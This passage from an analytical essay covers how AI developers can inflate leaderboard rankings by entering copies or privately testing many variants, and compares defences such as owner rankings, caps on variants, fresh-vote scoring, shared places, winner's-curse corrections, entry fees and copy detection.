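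They argue that private testing needs relatively few votes because a developer only has to compare its own variants. But private variants never meet on Arena, so the developer has to compare them through their results against public models. For a 95% chance of identifying the better of two variants that are 10 points apart, this takes about 6,500 votes for each variant, or 13,000 in total. If the variants met directly, about 3,300 votes would be enough.

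If a developer skips the tests and guesses wrong, its best public score is the weaker variant's. YRWR therefore rewards developers that can evaluate their own models well. Large developers can probably do this more easily, which could add to their existing advantage in private testing.

### Adding or withdrawing copies after the votes arrive

The theorem assumes that developers submit all entries at the same time, but a live arena accepts them continuously. A developer can enter one copy, watch its score, and then add another at the top of its own ranking. Hays and colleagues describe this attack and leave a solution to future work.

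Suppose the model's true score is 1,500 and the first copy gets exactly that. The developer ranks a second copy above it, and the second copy gets 1,496, which lowers the first copy to 1,496 as well. The developer then ranks a third copy above both, and it gets 1,507. No copy is ranked above the third to cap its score, so the developer stops there with a score 7 points too high. An unlucky copy lowers the developer's best score only until a luckier copy is ranked above it.

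The attack can also work for a weaker model. If the model is 5 points worse than a rival whose score has settled at its true value, and each copy's score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the developer needs about 30 copies for an even chance that at least one scores higher than the rival.

The platform could require developers to rank new entries last, but this would penalise real progress. Amazon's experimental Nova model gained about 80 points over six versions. If each new version had been ranked last, the latest could not have scored higher than the first.

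Withdrawals create another loophole under YRWR. A developer could enter ten copies at once, wait for the scores, and then remove the cap on the luckiest copy by withdrawing every copy it had ranked higher. Arena doesn't let developers stop the testing of a public model, but it removes a model whose API closes within 30 days of launch, so a developer could withdraw copies by closing their APIs. The platform could prevent this by continuing to apply a withdrawn entry's score to the entries ranked below it.

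### One developer under several names

YRWR caps scores only within one developer's list, so the platform has to know who owns each entry. Hays and colleagues take the list of developers as given and don't analyse false identities. But it follows from the mechanism that a developer registered under two names would have two first choices, and neither could cap the other. If it registered under ten names and competed against nine equal rivals, its chance of first place would return to 53%.

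Creating a fake developer is harder than submitting extra entries. Arena's autumn 2026 policy accepts only "first-party foundation models", a condition the April 2026 version did not include. This should exclude a reseller that puts its own name on someone else's model. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a subsidiary, or to a partner that slightly retrains an open-weight model and releases the result.

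A developer would also get less credit for a win under another name. This weakens the incentive to use other names if the developer wants publicity, but not if it mainly wants to push a rival out of first place.

### Owner rankings in peer review

Conference organisers have more experience with self-ranking than arena operators do. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposed the Isotonic Mechanism, in which authors with several submissions rank them. The mechanism then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit the author's order. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. YRWR would replace both with the lower score, giving 8, 4, 4 and 3.

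The choice between average and minimum matters when a developer can enter copies. The next table shows the developer's best score in the earlier example with copies at 1,500 and 1,506.

| Rule | 1,500 ranked first | 1,506 ranked first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's current rule | 1,506 | 1,506 | 1,506 |
| Isotonic Mechanism | 1,503 | 1,506 | 1,504.5 |
| YRWR | 1,500 | 1,506 | 1,503 |

Averaging removes only half of the gain. Su's theory doesn't address copies because it assumes a fixed set of papers. He proves that an author does best by ranking truthfully if the author knows the true order, the errors in the review scores follow the same pattern for every paper, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before. With truthful rankings, the total squared error of the scores is no greater on average than without them. YRWR has no equivalent guarantee for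 total error, so it gives up some accuracy to protect better against copies.

For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected rankings from 1,342 authors of 2,592 submissions. The rankings did not affect which papers the conference accepted. To test the mechanism, they treated one randomly chosen review score for each paper as the raw score and the average of the others as a stand-in for its quality. The scores adjusted using the rankings were closer to that average than the raw scores were.

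Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder* that the benefit was larger for authors with more papers. The mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two submissions, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who each ranked 17 submissions.

Authors knew something about their papers' quality, but reviewers often disagreed with them. For 42.2% of the authors, the paper they ranked lowest scored at least as high as the one they ranked highest. On average, the authors had estimated a 36.6% chance of this. Reviewers' scores are noisy, so some of these disagreements were probably not the authors' mistakes. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by Su and Su, describes a follow-up study in which papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest.

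ICML cautiously began using self-rankings in its 2026 review process. Participation is optional, and the rankings alone don't determine whether a paper is accepted. If an author's ranking implies a very different score from the reviewers', the conference alerts the area chair who oversees the paper, without revealing whether the implied score is higher or lower. The area chair can recheck the reviews or find another reviewer. Rankings would have much more power in an arena that adopted YRWR, because they would directly change the published scores.

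The *Rejoinder*, dated May 2026, describes ICML 2026 as the first use of the mechanism with real consequences and says results from a randomised experiment are due later in the year. It also discusses how authors might exploit the system, by submitting extra low-effort papers to change their rankings or by ranking a safe paper below a borderline one to help both get accepted. Developers could try similar tricks on an arena, and could repeat them more often because an arena accepts entries all year.

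No arena appears to have adopted YRWR. To use it, Arena would have to collect each developer's ranking of its own models before public voting began and exclude votes from private tests, but its autumn 2026 policy doesn't provide for either.

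## Which other defences work, and what do they cost?

Several simpler defences work, but most block only one of the three advantages of extra entries: lucky scores in private tests, lucky copies on the public board, and shifts in rivals' scores that persist even with unlimited votes. Most of the alternatives require less of developers than YRWR, though some remove more real improvement than luck.

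### Publishing every score

Singh and colleagues want Arena to permanently publish the score of every variant it tests and to stop developers from withdrawing results. They also want developers to disclose how many variants they tested before a launch, including in earlier rounds.

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the best score is 13 points too high on average. Publishing all the scores wouldn't change that, but readers would also see the other 26, whose average is a much better estimate of the model's quality. If all 27 were listed on the main leaderboard, though, the developer would still have 27 chances at first place.

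Requiring developers to publish every failed experiment burdens those with unfinished models, and they may stop testing in the arena. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has good uses, including keeping a model anonymous before its release.

### A cap of three

Singh and colleagues also propose a public limit on private variants, for example three per developer at a time. If three variants are equally good and the noise in their scores is normally distributed, the best score is too high by an average of 3/(2√π), or 0.85, standard errors. With 3,000 votes per variant, that is 5 points. The table's last column gives the developer's chance of ranking above nine equally good rivals with one entry each, if the chosen variant keeps its test votes.

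| Equal variants | Average excess in points | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 53% |
| 27 | 13 | 75% |
| 100 | 16 | 92% |

With unlimited entry, a developer's chance of winning approaches 100% as it enters more copies. The cap holds that chance at 25%, and if all ten developers use their full allowance, each has a 10% chance again. Messing resampled real Arena votes and got a similar figure for 27 variants, about 10 points when each had 3,464 votes, the median at launch. His estimate for a single AI judge with one prompt was 41 points, so a cap would matter more on such a leaderboard.

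Singh and colleagues' summary caps only the variants tested at the same time, so a developer could test nine batches of three, one after another, and keep the best of 27. Their fuller recommendation caps the variants for each model launch, which prevents this if the platform can define a launch. They want the cap to apply to the whole developer, because a platform that reaches models through an API can't check whether two of them differ in type or size.

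A cap also makes it harder for developers to find better models. In the earlier example, where true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 variants gains 17 points from quality and 7 from luck, while the best of three gains only 7 from quality and 3 from luck. The cap therefore removes 10 points of real improvement along with 4 points of luck, unless the developer can find its best variant by other means.

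### Counting only fresh votes

Scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release removes all 7 points of luck in that example and keeps the 17 real ones. The platform needs to know only when each vote arrived and when the developer chose, but the developer waits longer for a precise score.

Machine-learning contests have long done something similar. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, uses one part of a hidden test set to rank entrants during a contest and the rest to decide the final result. In one photo-rating contest, 3,600 test items determined the public scores and the other 8,400 determined the final scores.

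Fresh votes don't help against copies that all stay public, or offset the value of the prompts a developer collects during testing.

### One entry per developer

A platform could let each developer nominate one entry for the main ranking before voting starts. If one of ten equal developers has ten copies, it has to pick one, and its chance of first place stays at 10%. If the platform also leaves the other nine copies out of the Bradley–Terry fit, they can't shift anyone's score. Combined with fresh votes, this blocks all three routes, provided the platform knows who owns each entry.

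Showing each developer's best score looks almost the same on the page but still rewards luck. The developer with ten copies would again lead 53% of the time, because its luckiest copy's score would be the one shown. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues plotted each developer's highest Arena score against its number of public models, and the two seemed to rise together. Better-funded developers probably build more models and better ones, but some of this pattern would appear even if every model were equally good.

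A developer has to nominate an entry before the votes that count are cast. If it could switch its nomination to whichever entry was ahead and keep that entry's votes, the leaderboard would again show the developer's best score. Each new nomination should therefore start with no votes.

Ranking only the model each developer nominates hurts honest developers with several products the most. In late November 2026, six of the top ten entries were Anthropic's and three were Google's, and a buyer may want to compare them. The platform could separately list the models that developers did not nominate, and allow a different nomination for each board, such as one for open-weight models.

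### Letting close entries share a place

Hays and colleagues note that a platform could use confidence intervals to assign ties. Ties remove most of the advantage a copy can gain by luck. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model against one equally good rival, and every entry has the same number of votes. In a strict ranking, one of the copies comes first 91% of the time. If entries with overlapping 95% confidence intervals share a place, a copy pushes the rival out of first place only about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the developer enters the model once.

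Xu and colleagues use a more formal method to group models on benchmarks into tiers. They record the range of ranks each model occupies across the repeated resampling of tasks described earlier. Starting from the top, they add models to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, this puts 13 of 173 models in the leading tier. Wider ranges enlarge the tier, to 24 models with 95% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges.

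Ties hide small but real leads, which hurts a developer that has just released a slightly better model. They can also reward entries with few votes. Suppose a new entry is truly 20 points worse than the leader, and has 1,000 votes and an interval of ±22, while the leader's interval is ±5. The intervals would overlap about 70% of the time, so the weaker model would usually share first place. A platform could prevent this by requiring a narrower interval before an entry can share a top rank.

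### Correcting the winner's score

Statisticians call the upward error in a winning score the winner's curse. One way to correct it, which Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed in *Inference on Winners* (2024), takes account of the fact that the analyst is looking at this entry because it won. According to Xu and colleagues, such methods need a separate derivation for each way of choosing the winner. They propose a resampling method instead, which works as follows on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

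1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models on them.
2. Measure how far the winner's score on this sample exceeds its own score on the full test.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the results, and multiply by √(268/500) to match the noise in the full test.
4. Subtract the result from the leader's published score, and do the same for every other position.

The 0.9-point correction mentioned earlier lowers the two tied leaders to 78.3%, and the third model falls from 78.8% to 78.2%. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7.

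The correction makes the scores more accurate, but in this case the leaders stay in front, so a developer seeking first place would still gain from luck. The method also corrects only for the entries included, and Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the problems it doesn't address. To account for that, an arena would have to include the private variants that developers withdrew.

Even with those variants, the size of the correction depends on how much they differ in quality. In the earlier example with 27 unequal variants, luck adds 7 points to the winner's score. A platform that assumed the variants were all equal would subtract 13 points, 6 of which reflect real quality. It would do better to use the variants' scores to estimate how much they differ in quality, then subtract only the points due to luck.

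### Two lessons from machine-learning contests

ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. In June 2015, its organisers announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. They barred the team for a year. The limit applied to each account, so the team could get around it by opening more accounts.

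Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tried to make repeated submissions less useful instead of counting them. Their method handles each team's entries in four steps:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden test set.
2. Compare the result with the team's last published score.
3. If it is better by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

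A team learns very little from a submission that fails to clear the margin, which matters because precise feedback can reveal the hidden answers. An entrant with no skill at the task can submit random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. In a simulation with 1,000 hidden labels in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), this raised the displayed score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The Ladder withstood the same attack.

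It also caused little disruption when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to an ordinary Kaggle competition. The resulting ranking was very close to the original.

Extra accounts weaken the protection. Zheng proved that the error stays within a limit proportional to

(M × log k / n)^(1/3)

where M is the number of accounts, k the number of submissions and n the number of test items. More submissions hardly change this limit, but eight accounts double it. An entrant that opens a new account for every submission gets no resistance at all. Blum and Hardt's alternative is to run one Ladder for each rank instead of each team, so that a newcomer has to clear the margin against the current holder of a place, whoever owns the account.

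The Ladder is less effective on an arena than on a fixed test set. Each copy on an arena gets its own votes, so an identical model can clear the margin by luck, which can't happen on a fixed test if the copies give the same answers. The organiser of a fixed test can also compare two entries question by question, which cancels out the difficulty of the questions. An arena can't use a published score as a fixed target, because opponents join and leave and the site refits every score as votes arrive.

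Suppose an arena required a 5-point improvement to take first place, and the leader's score had settled at its true value. Each copy of an equally good model, scored with a standard error of 2.5 points, would have a 2.3% chance of taking first place. The developer would need about 30 copies for an even chance that at least one succeeded. But a model that was truly 4 points better would fail on its first attempt two times in three.

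### Sharing out the votes by owner

Extra entries also attract votes and prompts. Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, in which a platform repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and must balance trying new ones against using the best so far. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) considers owners who earn a share of the reward whenever the platform picks one of their options.

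A standard method called UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the platform has tried that option. After 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.14 for an option with 1,000 trials and 1.36 for one with ten. A new copy therefore gets many trials just because it is new. Shin, Lee and Ok proved that an owner always gains by adding more copies under UCB1, whatever the other owners do.

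Their remedy has the platform apply the formula twice, first to pick an owner, using the combined record of all that owner's options, and then to pick one of those options. Copies no longer bring an owner more trials, and they slow the platform's search for the owner's best option, so an owner does at least as well without them. A tiny registration fee would discourage owners who still add copies because doing so is free.

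That proof assumes owners know how good their options are. Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2023), in *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*, showed that the two-step method can fail when owners know only the range of likely qualities. They restored the guarantee with a method that gives each option a fixed number of trials before committing to the best.

Arena doesn't use UCB1. It usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing, so a developer that enters more copies still gets more appearances. If one developer enters ten copies and nine others enter one model each, the first gets 10 of every 19 appearances. Choosing a developer first, and then one of its models, would keep that share at one in ten. Singh and colleagues recommend favouring pairs whose results are still uncertain, which would make the problem worse because new copies have few votes.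 Under the formula they quote, a pair with 10 votes gets about 30 times as much weight as an equally variable pair with 100 votes.

Owner-first sampling alone could increase the role of luck in leaderboard rankings, because each copy would get fewer votes. If the ten developers' entries make 300,000 appearances in total, equal sampling by entry leaves the best of the ten copies with a score about 4 points too high on average. With owner-first sampling, each copy gets only 3,000 votes, and the best scores 10 points too high. Shin, Lee and Ok's guarantee covers the reward from being picked, not from ranking first, so an arena would need to combine their method with a nominated entry or YRWR. Developers with many real products would also wait longer for reliable scores.

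### Charging for entries

A fee can discourage copies even when the platform doesn't know who owns them. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example in which a player with x identities competes for a reward R against y others, and each identity costs c. The player's expected payoff is

R × x / (x + y) − c × x

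With a reward of 10, three rivals and a cost of 0.1 per identity, a player earns 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. This fee is far too low to deter extra identities, and by the same formula the player earns the most with 14.

If n developers with equally good models compete on an arena, a second entry raises one developer's chance of finishing first by (n − 1) / (n(n + 1)). An entry fee deters that second entry if it exceeds the same share of the value of first place, which is 15% with four developers and about 8% with ten. If first place were worth $1 million, the fee with ten developers would have to be more than about $82,000 per entry.

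A university lab could hardly afford that fee. Making the first entry free would help, but then the platform would need to know who owns each entry, and a developer could register under several names. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also study rules that shrink the total reward as more identities join. An arena can't shrink the reward, because it comes from customers, investors and the press.

### Detecting copies

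A platform could instead look for copies by examining the models' answers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest blocking the submission of many similar models at once, and they show that answers contain clues to which model wrote them. For open-weight models, they calculated the probability of a given answer under each candidate model and attributed the answer to the best match. This identified models with a precision above 80%. For models available only through an API, they compared the text with a sample answer from each candidate, which was less reliable but better than chance.

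Recognising a known model is easier than proving that two entries are the same model when the developer is trying to hide it. Hays and colleagues point out that the platform may not have access to a proprietary model's weights, and that a developer could change them slightly to avoid detection. A different tone or a little extra training might be enough. A strict detector would also flag honest entries, such as Meta's two for Llama 3.1 405B. Similar scores don't show that two entries are the same model, because many different models on the board have similar scores.

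Fleisig and colleagues also tested a defence that doesn't require detection. They ranked the models by head-to-head results and gave less weight to wins by low-ranked models. At their preferred setting, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. This cut the largest boost that ten well-chosen copies produced from 15 places to 8, but the average boost rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting also changes the ranking even when nobody has entered copies. The clone-proof ratings described earlier completely remove the distortion caused by exact copies.

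### Training for the leaderboard

None of these rules stops a developer from tailoring a single model to the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game in which a benchmark's designer first chooses how to evaluate models, and developers then decide how much to spend on improving their scores. One remedy they analyse is tune-before-test, which gives every model the same training for the benchmark before evaluation, so that a developer gains less from having trained for it in advance. This would be hard to apply on Arena, which can't train the many models it reaches only through an API.

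### The defences compared

| Defence | Luck in private tests | Luck among public copies | Distortion with unlimited votes | What the platform needs | Main cost to honest developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every score | Reveals it | No effect | No effect | A record of all tests | Exposes unfinished models |
| Cap of three variants | Limits it | Limits it if the cap covers public entries | Limits it if the cap covers public entries | Knowledge of owners | Fewer real improvements found |
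| Fresh votes only | Removes it | No effect | No effect | Dates of votes and releases | Longer wait for a precise score |
| One nominated entry | Removes it if votes are fresh | Removes it | Removes it if the fit leaves out other entries | Knowledge of owners | Other products leave the main ranking |
| Each developer's best score | No effect | No effect | No effect | Knowledge of owners | Other products leave the main ranking |
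| Shared places | Mostly removes the reward | Mostly removes the reward | No effect | Reliable intervals | Hides small real leads |
| Winner's-curse correction | Corrects the score if it includes withdrawn variants | Corrects the score, but may not change the order | No effect | All tested scores | Can remove real gains |
| Ladder with a margin | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect | A stable score to beat | Blocks small real improvements |
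| Owner-first sampling | No effect | Removes extra traffic, but can increase luck | No effect | Knowledge of owners | Fewer votes for each product |
| Entry fee | Deters it if high enough | Deters it if high enough | Deters it if high enough | An estimate of what first place is worth | Shuts out poorer labs |
| Copy detection | Catches careless copying | Catches careless copying | Catches careless copying | A reliable similarity test | False alarms for related products |
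| Less weight for low-ranked models' wins | No effect | Not tested | Reduces the largest boosts | Head-to-head results | Changes the ranking even without copies |
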